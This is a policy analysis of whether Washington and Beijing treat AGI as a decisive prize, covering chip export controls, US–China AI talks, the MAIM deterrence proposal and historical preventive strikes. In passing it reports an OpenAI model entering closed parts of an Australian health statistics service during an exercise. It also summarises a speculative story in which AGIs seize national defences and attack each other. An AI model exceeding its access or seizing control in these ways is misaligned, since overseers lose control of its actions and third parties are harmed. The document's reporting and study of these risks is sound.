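Beijing has been much more relaxed about the models themselves. In July 2026 the company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with over two trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights. Regulators apparently let the launch go ahead without close scrutiny. It persuaded some Americans that China was closer to the frontier than they had thought. That summer, heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

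In October, after months of press reports about possible restrictions, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Days later, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposed rules would not cover websites and apps, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models through them.

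One of Chan's three signs has changed slightly. Chinese companies can still publish their models, but the state is building a way to stop them. The early approvals suggest that the state doesn't want to block many releases yet. The third sign, Beijing's appetite for American chips, still suggests that China isn't sprinting to AGI.

The new controls may also reflect confidence more than fear of losing. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese AI policy shifts between control and growth as Beijing's view of its own strength changes. The government has more to protect now that Chinese companies' models are worth stealing.

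### After Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations, none of them Chinese companies. This was more likely than most events to persuade Beijing that the leader in AI could do great harm to everyone else.

The first reactions were fairly calm. Much of one Chinese commentary, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, was about Anthropic's service failures and a source code leak. In June Anthropic warned that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years, and called for laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. An article in China-US Focus treated Mythos mainly as a chance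 for China to show that it could govern AI better than the West.

Officials were more worried in private. By August they feared that someone could use Mythos and similar American models against China, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in a story excerpted in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) notes that this fear sat awkwardly with China's public praise of open AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime.

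These worries don't require any belief in AGI, because they are about a weapon that already exists. A hacking model can be used to steal secrets or shut down a power grid, but defenders can fix the flaws it finds, and other countries can build similar models. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year. A government that believed him had reason to worry for some months, but not to think it had lost for good.

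Automated AI research is more relevant to the second belief, because the dominance doctrine relies on it to turn a small lead into a permanent one. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP in September that a "worrying pace of AI development through automation" was one reason AI had moved up the government's list of priorities. But he also said that Beijing still sees AI as a general-purpose technology, not a "god-in-a-box" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*). He said officials think of AI much as people think of electricity or cars, as very useful and manageable with regulation. Experts quoted that month in the Party-owned Global Times also rejected a "winner-takes-all lens" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

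Chinese leaders now also see advanced AI as a security problem, and they guard the people who build it. The 2025 view that the government is interested only in putting AI to use is therefore out of date. The sceptics' more important judgment, that Beijing isn't organising itself to reach AGI first, still fits what it has done.

China's refusal of American calls for a slowdown is harder to interpret. A country that was behind and thought the leader was about to pull ahead permanently would have a strong reason to want everyone to stop. China's leaders may not believe that anyone is about to do so, or they may suspect a trick. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries about others using "security" as a tool to restrict its technology. A government with that worry might refuse a pause even if it feared what American laboratories would build next.

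## Chip sales and AI talks between Washington and Beijing

China suspects that Washington uses "security" as an excuse to hold it back, largely because of American limits on chip sales. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia designs the best of them. A government sure that AGI would be decisive should refuse to sell its rival the chips needed to build it, and a rival that agrees should buy every chip it can get. Yet Washington has been willing to sell China a powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, since December 2025, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them.

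The American offer to sell H200 chips to China would be strange if Trump thought AGI was near and decisive. Suppose China spent $20 billion a year on the chips, all of it profit for the United States, and losing the race to AGI cost Americans only one year's output, about $30 trillion. The sales would be worth making only if they raised China's chance of winning by less than 0.07 percentage points. A rival's permanent dominance would cost far more than a year's output, so the acceptable increase would be even smaller.

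The best defence of the sales is that they lower China's chances of reaching AGI first. When Chinese companies buy chips from Nvidia instead of Huawei, Chinese chipmakers get less money and practice. But Nvidia's chips help China train models within months, while the harm to Huawei would take years to matter. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 should therefore oppose the sales even if they accepted the argument about Huawei, while someone who expected it in 2045 could reasonably support them.

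### From controls to licensed sales

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and restricted the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the limits, and a year later the administration banned those too. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". It was worried about military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

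The chip ban was expensive, because China had provided between a fifth and a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Officials' willingness to impose it anyway is evidence that they thought AI mattered to armies. It is much weaker evidence about their view of AGI, since stopping China from improving its missile guidance would justify the same ban, and Washington had restricted exports of powerful computers since the Cold War.

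A week before leaving office in January 2025, Biden extended the controls to most of the world. His AI Diffusion Rule would have let close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on China. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for the world's AI to run on "American rails" and raised concerns about cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS quoted Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, predicting that AI "will only grow more powerful" and produce models with significant civilian and military uses. He looked further ahead than the 2023 explanation did, but described a more dangerous technology rather than a race with a permanent winner.

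The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, but in July it let them resume. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that the sales were part of a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from them.

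In December 2025 Trump offered China Nvidia's H200 chip, which has almost seven times the H20's raw computing power. He asked for 25% of the revenue and promised that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. He withheld the newer Blackwell chips. Under rules from January 2026, the Commerce Department considers each application separately, an independent laboratory tests the chips, and China can buy at most half as many as American customers do.

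If the US government had thought these chips might decide who dominates the world, it would not have allowed their sale to China in return for magnets and a quarter of the revenue. It showed that it cared about staying ahead by withholding its best chips, the Blackwells, but selling the next-best ones suggests that it expected a long competition.

### Few orders from China

By May 2026 the H200 sales had stalled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's trip to Beijing at the last minute, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* called the discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted" and described the H200 dispute as an impasse.

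Six months later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and Trump's main negotiator with China, told CNBC that there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had a reason to stress the lack of orders, because so few sales can't do much harm.

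Still, Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases for more than a year. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, and the company denied there were any. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs agents not to let H200s in. The authorities later approved some imports, but by then companies knew that officials preferred they not buy the chips.

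Fear of dependence is the obvious explanation. Washington had cut off H20 sales with almost no warning, and Lutnick's remark about addiction probably added to the fear. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

Fear of an embargo is a better reason for China to stockpile American chips than to refuse them, because chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working after the embargo began. Huawei stockpiled chips in 2020 before an American ban took effect. Fear of back doors is a stronger reason to refuse, at least for sensitive work. Refusing chips for ordinary AI training makes most sense if a government wants to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers and thinks it has time to wait for their chips.

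### Rented computing

Chinese companies may also have ordered few H200s because they could rent newer chips abroad. American controls covered shipping chips to China but not renting them elsewhere, so a Chinese company could train a model in a Malaysian data centre.

On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies based in China and has more than 12 million units of computing power, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The xAI cluster in Memphis had more than 100 times that capacity in 2024. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

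Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. The administration also exempted systems that recommend products or videos, which suggests it was targeting companies that train advanced models.

The official purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The House had already passed a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to cover remote access. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia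 chips to China. Pressure from Congress and the scandal could explain the timing even if Trump's expectations of AI had not changed.

The new rule is good evidence that Washington wants to slow China's best AI developers, but it came four years after the first controls. Officials who thought AGI was close and decisive would be unlikely to have let Chinese companies rent American chips for that long. The administration was still willing to let China buy H200s after announcing the rule. Bessent confirmed on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and called this a "very firm line".

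### What the chip trade implies

American policy looks most like that of a government confident in a long contest. Lutnick's plan to make Chinese developers dependent would take years to work, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are years behind. But a government that doubted AGI was near would adopt much the same policy, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart. Trump might even think AGI is near but the American lead is too big for some H200s to matter. On any of these readings, he isn't afraid that China will soon gain permanent superiority, and the peak hypothesis requires that somebody fear this.

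The policy also partly reflects which officials won the latest dispute in Washington. BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. Bessent had openly disagreed with Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later told CNBC that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. If a few officials fear a Chinese AGI, they have had enough influence to tighten the rules but not to end the sales.

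Fear of dependence explains why Beijing wants its own chips, but not why it would accept having fewer chips now. Leaders who give up computing power today for independence later probably think that AGI is some way off, or that they could recover from coming second. The evidence for this is weaker while Chinese companies can rent foreign chips. The evidence will be much stronger if the November rule works and Beijing still discourages H200 purchases.

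### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments announced no agreement and held no second round while Biden was president.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments announced their agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses a real danger, because a faulty warning system with the authority to launch missiles could start a war that nobody wanted. But it has little to do with the peak hypothesis, because a president could order a nuclear attack to stop a rival from reaching AGI and still comply with the Lima statement.

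### The September summit

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced a new AI dialogue, but CSIS noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. By September Washington was more interested. The two sides held their first AI session as part of their regular trade consultations, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

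The American delegation in Geneva had come from the State Department and the National Security Council. Putting AI on the same agenda as tariffs suggests that neither government saw AI as mainly a question of nuclear strategy. AI and tariffs may also have shared an agenda just because Bessent handles most of Trump's business with China.

On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He was at least partly right about China. Both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down, ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported. Xi did, however, urge that AI stay under human control, according to The Business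 Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these seventh, after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The order may mean nothing, but an agreement about a decisive strategic prize would probably appear higher on the list.

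ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese descriptions, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese text used "AI".

The governments differ more over where the talks should lead. At a press conference in Beijing, a foreign reporter suggested that the new arrangement was closer to the American preference for narrow talks on safety and warnings than to China's broader ideas about ethics and global rules. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI but China was willing to keep talking directly to the United States, according to the Russian news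 agency Sputnik.

Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) also reported his accord with six American technology companies. The rejection was fairly consistent with his earlier position. He would accept a way to report accidents, which limits nobody, but not rules that might slow American companies.

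### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

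China's public summary did not mention testing or human authority over important decisions, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Bessent may have been describing what the Americans wanted rather than what the two sides had agreed to.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If Xi did accept this, the agreement extends the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war.

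Chinese accounts don't confirm it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither this article nor Xinhua's longer Chinese account mentions military decisions. The Chinese account does include Trump's wish for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, which the English version leaves out.

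| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange after September | By November | In November |
| Work planned for the talks | Risks and benefits; Bessent adds testing and human control | Risks and benefits |
| Military AI at Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in major military actions | No mention; AI must stay under human control |

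Bessent may have stretched a general remark by Xi into a military agreement, or the leaders may have agreed on more than China wanted to publish. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Both armies are buying autonomous weapons, so both have a reason to keep the understanding vague. For example, if an officer approved a raid and drones chose their targets hours later, either government could still claim that a human had been involved.

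### Accidents or permanent superiority?

These agreements deal with accidents, misuse and misunderstanding. The incident channel is the most useful of them. EconoTimes gives the example of an OpenAI model that entered closed parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If an American model entered a Chinese military network in the same way, Chinese officers might think the United States was preparing an attack, and a quick explanation could reassure them.

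The channel would be more useful if both sides knew when to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents it would cover. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even with better criteria, a government that had sabotaged a rival's data centre could use the channel to claim the damage was an accident, and a government that had suffered a real accident might not be believed.

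Some people compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 to prevent misunderstandings, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they could exchange messages. In 1972 they dealt with a fear much closer to the peak hypothesis, that one side might build missile defences good enough to let it strike first and survive. They signed a treaty that limited each country to two missile defence sites, and they used satellites to check compliance.

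A similar agreement on AGI might cap the size of training clusters, let inspectors into data centres, or commit whoever built AGI first to share the benefits. The published accounts of the talks contain no such terms, and Trump has rejected even milder limits. This is some evidence that neither leader is very worried about the other gaining permanent superiority.

It isn't conclusive, because leaders who had that fear might see the commitment problem and not bother to negotiate. A cap on training is also harder to verify than the number of missile sites, and the superpowers took nine years to get from the hotline to the treaty. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

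In September the US and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This was one of the most useful agreements for preventing nuclear war, though it wasn't about AI. The memorandum could help in any dangerous incident, including a limited attack on an AI project.

Xi and Trump also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear strategists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first, but Chinese officials use it here for the whole relationship, including trade, drugs and Taiwan. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the remaining business for that meeting is tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce.

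## Whether either government treats a rival's AGI as grounds for attack

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI accidents, but not about what happens if one of them thinks the other is about to win for good. The peak hypothesis requires a government to believe that stopping a rival's AGI is worth risking war. American researchers have written a lot about attacks to stop a rival's AGI, and in August 2026 a former White House official proposed that the United States start preparing for one. The two governments have said much less, so it helps to know how quiet governments usually are before a preventive strike.

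### Before the raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France and was about to start up. Israel had spent years trying to stop the project by other means. Its diplomats pressed France and Italy to stop helping Iraq. In April 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, blew up parts of the reactor near Toulon just before France was due to ship them. A year later an Egyptian scientist who worked for the Iraqi programme was murdered in a Paris hotel, and many suspected Israel of that too. The Israeli cabinet approved an air strike in principle in October 1980, and the pilots practised for months.

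Israel kept its plan to bomb Iraq's reactor secret, but its officials complained about the reactor in public. After the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it. Begin also had to strike before the reactor started running, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material around Baghdad. The peak hypothesis predicts the same pressure to strike before a rival finishes building AGI. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Begin was risking far less than Trump or Xi would.

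The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and these cases are closer to the present one. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop China's bomb or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow hit China's nuclear sites, but the Soviets didn't attack.

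The public learned the details of Kennedy's inquiry only decades later, so a government can think seriously about a preventive attack without outsiders knowing. But a government that attacks will probably have first pressured the rival's suppliers, tried sabotage or sounded out other countries, and some of that tends to become known.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States has taken one of the steps that Israel took against Iraq's reactor. It persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, much as Israel pressed France, which was supplying the reactor. But the United States then offered China the H200, a slightly older chip, and Israel made no comparable offer to Iraq.

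American AI strategy is mostly about outbuilding China. The AI Action Plan and the National Security Strategy contain no threat to attack a Chinese AGI project, and the passages on general AI in China's national plans don't mention stopping anyone else from developing it. Classified plans for an attack may exist, but they would be weak evidence of what a president intends, because military staffs plan for many unlikely wars. In 1930, for example, the American army had a plan for invading Canada.

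Trump has shown with Iran that he is willing to attack preventively and to say beforehand what would make him do it. He said repeatedly that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, gave it a deadline for a deal, and in June 2025 ordered the bombing of three of its nuclear sites. In his remarks on the AI race, he has instead talked about power stations, chips and America's lead. He might be more careful with China because it can retaliate with nuclear weapons, but that would still mean he doesn't think stopping China from building AGI is worth the risk.

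Published nuclear policy doesn't name a rival's AGI as a reason for war. Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", to defend the vital interests of the United States or its allies. A president could claim that a Chinese superintelligence qualified. But training a model isn't an attack, and the 2018 review, from Trump's first term, gave only attacks as examples of such circumstances, including attacks on civilians, infrastructure and nuclear forces.

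China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear strike on an American AGI project but not hacking or conventional bombing. Many American strategists doubt that China would keep the promise in a war that was going badly.

China has some of the means for sabotage. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies. That access might let them cut power to a data centre. But the agencies thought the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, and the most likely one is over Taiwan.

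### A proposal to plan for strikes

Jacob Stokes, who worked on Obama's national security staff and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to prepare for a possible Chinese AGI. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he recommends a scenario exercise to work out at what point and how officials might try to prevent one. The options include diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres. He also wants the government to prepare to copy or steal Chinese AGI if China develops it first. A week after publication, he told an online audience that the Pentagon and the NSA should start working out what intelligence would justify such actions.

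The proposal is more cautious than some of the headlines about it. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, Stokes called military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

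Stokes doesn't speak for the government. He is asking officials to begin this work, which suggests he doesn't know of any under way, though serving officials might not tell him if there were. Within days, the Chinese news site China.com reported the proposal under a headline calling it extremely reckless, apparently borrowing the phrase from an American critic, the arms analyst William Hartung. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that strikes were closer to American policy than they are.

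Stokes doesn't accept the dominance doctrine. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. He also doubts that AGI is the main goal of China's AI community. He still wants to plan for strikes. This makes the peak hypothesis a little more plausible, because officials might consider an attack without being sure that AGI is decisive, although planning an attack requires much less conviction than ordering one.

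Stokes's account also shows why it would be hard to choose when to attack. He divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Begin knew roughly when the Osirak reactor would start up, but Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor visible, so a president might not know which phase the world was in.

### Deterrence by sabotage

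The best-known argument that states would attack a rival's AGI project comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive.

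Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a state that sees its rival trying to get superintelligence alone. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it loses control. The first state fears for its survival in both cases, so it sabotages the project. It could secretly degrade a training run, attack the data centre with malware or, as a last resort, bomb it. Each side knows the other would do this, so neither tries to get superintelligence alone. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside those centres.

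*Superintelligence Strategy* says that the superpowers are already approaching mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters each state from seeking AI dominance. This is a claim about what governments believe, but the paper mostly argues that they ought to be afraid. A threat deters only if the other side has heard it and takes it seriously. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that MAIM works only if the important players already believe in it.

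In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that neither government seems so far to treat a rival's AGI as grounds for attack. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese officials suggest that they expect a gradual competition and don't see a moment of great strategic disadvantage coming. Mazarr is summarizing other people's reports, but because he describes officials' actual fears, his account is more useful here than another account of what they should fear.

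Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also think the threat isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also couldn't be sure how far the other had progressed, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block the attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry. Mazarr expects both sides to watch each other with near paranoia.

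Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that bombing data centres would only buy time, because researchers would keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power. They also worry that as laboratories improve their security, hacking and covert sabotage could stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. A government might then fire at a building because it wrongly believed its rival was secretly training a superintelligence there. Even so, they don't reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

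In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics. They mainly argue that building superintelligence creates the danger, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly invent "superweapons", so its rivals would want to sabotage it. Agreed rules could make the rivals' behaviour more predictable. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival could even consider building superintelligence an act of war.

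This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would cause the instability, but it assumes the fear exists. If Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, they have no impulse to sabotage for MAIM to redirect. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims and examines each separately. One is that China would believe in superintelligence, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

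The way American data centres are built is also some evidence that the US government doesn't expect an attack on them. Companies train their models in huge data centres above ground, at well-known addresses, and xAI put one of its largest in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people. A government that expected missiles or saboteurs would presumably push companies to spread out and protect their computers, despite the cost. Data centres are vulnerable to attack. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in a conflict with the United States and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

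### What the other studies add

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme and RAND's Burdette at the other. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that leaders who believe in transformative AGI are the most likely to attack. Clark concludes from this that people who work on AI policy, who usually want to explain to officials how powerful AI could become, may make war more likely if they succeed. Officials' indifference to AGI may therefore be keeping the peace.

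Patell and Guest look at the problem from the weaker country's side. The worst case, which they call "trampling", is that the United States uses a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think Washington could lower the risk of war by showing that it wouldn't do this. A promise alone is not enough, because the embarrassment of breaking it might be trivial compared with world domination, and a later president might not feel bound by it. So they also consider measures that would make trampling harder, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave.

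Patell and Guest's most useful point for the peak hypothesis is that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it for trampling. If Chinese leaders gave each of these even odds, taking the earlier ones as given, they would put the chance of being trampled at one in eight, which is below the lowest credence that justified an attack in the earlier worked example. At two in three for each, the chance rises to about 30%, which would justify an attack if the downsides of attacking were small enough. Patell and Guest don't claim to know what odds Chinese leaders would give. They write only that foreign governments "might be extremely concerned", a possibility worth preparing for.

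Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that preventive war is one of five possible catastrophes that make racing a bad idea. They start with the opposing argument that each country is better off racing whatever the other does.

| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You don't race | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4, cut to 3 | 2, cut to 1 |

Each figure shows how good an outcome is for a country. The value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, since a rival that is falling behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. With these lower values, a country gains nothing by racing if the other holds back. The figures only rank the outcomes, so this conclusion depends on whether you accept the reasons for lowering the two values.

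They don't think this race has started. As evidence, they note that governments invest little in frontier AI, researchers move between countries, and companies publish many of their best models. China's travel limits have since weakened the point about researchers. In any case, their warning about preventive war applies only if states come to believe that AGI is decisive.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar judgement in their October 2026 paper on the three risks of an AI race: losing it, fighting a war over it and losing control of the AI. They think China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, and they see the H200 sales as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

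They also describe a more plausible way for AGI to contribute to a war than a missile strike on a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into fighting. Outsiders would then struggle to tell how much AGI contributed, because China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips.

Several strategists think attacking a rival's AI projects would be a mistake, though Washington may not take their advice. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster rather than on winning the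 race. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* includes the argument that even China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, because American nuclear weapons keep the United States secure.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from Marine Corps University Press, describes a scenario in which an American AGI takes control of the country's defences on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AGI decides that the American system is a threat and attacks, and the two systems send humanity back to the seventeenth century. The story is one author's speculation, not doctrine. Because an AGI makes the decision to attack, the story is not evidence of which fears would lead a human government to do so.

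### War games

War games put people in the position of leaders and record what they choose. The RAND exercises reported by Predd and colleagues are the most relevant because they were about the arrival of AGI. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI, reported after 43 games that races tended to be destabilising.

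CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise simulating a crisis over Taiwan, in which members of a House committee played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The AI attacked American ports to delay the American response rather than do permanent damage. The legislators protected the main transport hubs but neglected commercial services, so the AI also attacked the logistics software that shippers and the armed forces rely on.

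The exercise was useful practice for defending ports, but no participant had to decide whether to attack an AGI project. The AI's choices are also poor evidence of how Xi would act. Its designers had given it Chinese military doctrine and records of past hacking, which don't reveal Chinese leaders' private fears. Language models may also be too aggressive to stand in for him, since experiments cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation.

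Choices made in war games sometimes resemble those of real leaders. In September 1964 senior American officials played a game called Sigma II, in which the United States bombed North Vietnam without breaking its will. President Johnson began a long bombing campaign a few months later, with much the same result. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American war games from the Cold War and found that the experts and officials who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders, who would have to face the consequences, would probably be reluctant too, though they might still risk something smaller than a nuclear strike.

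Games about AGI are also limited because their designers tell the players that AGI has arrived or soon will, and usually that it matters a great deal. Real officials may not believe these things, so such a game can help show what they would do if they were convinced, but not whether they are.

### Krejsa's question

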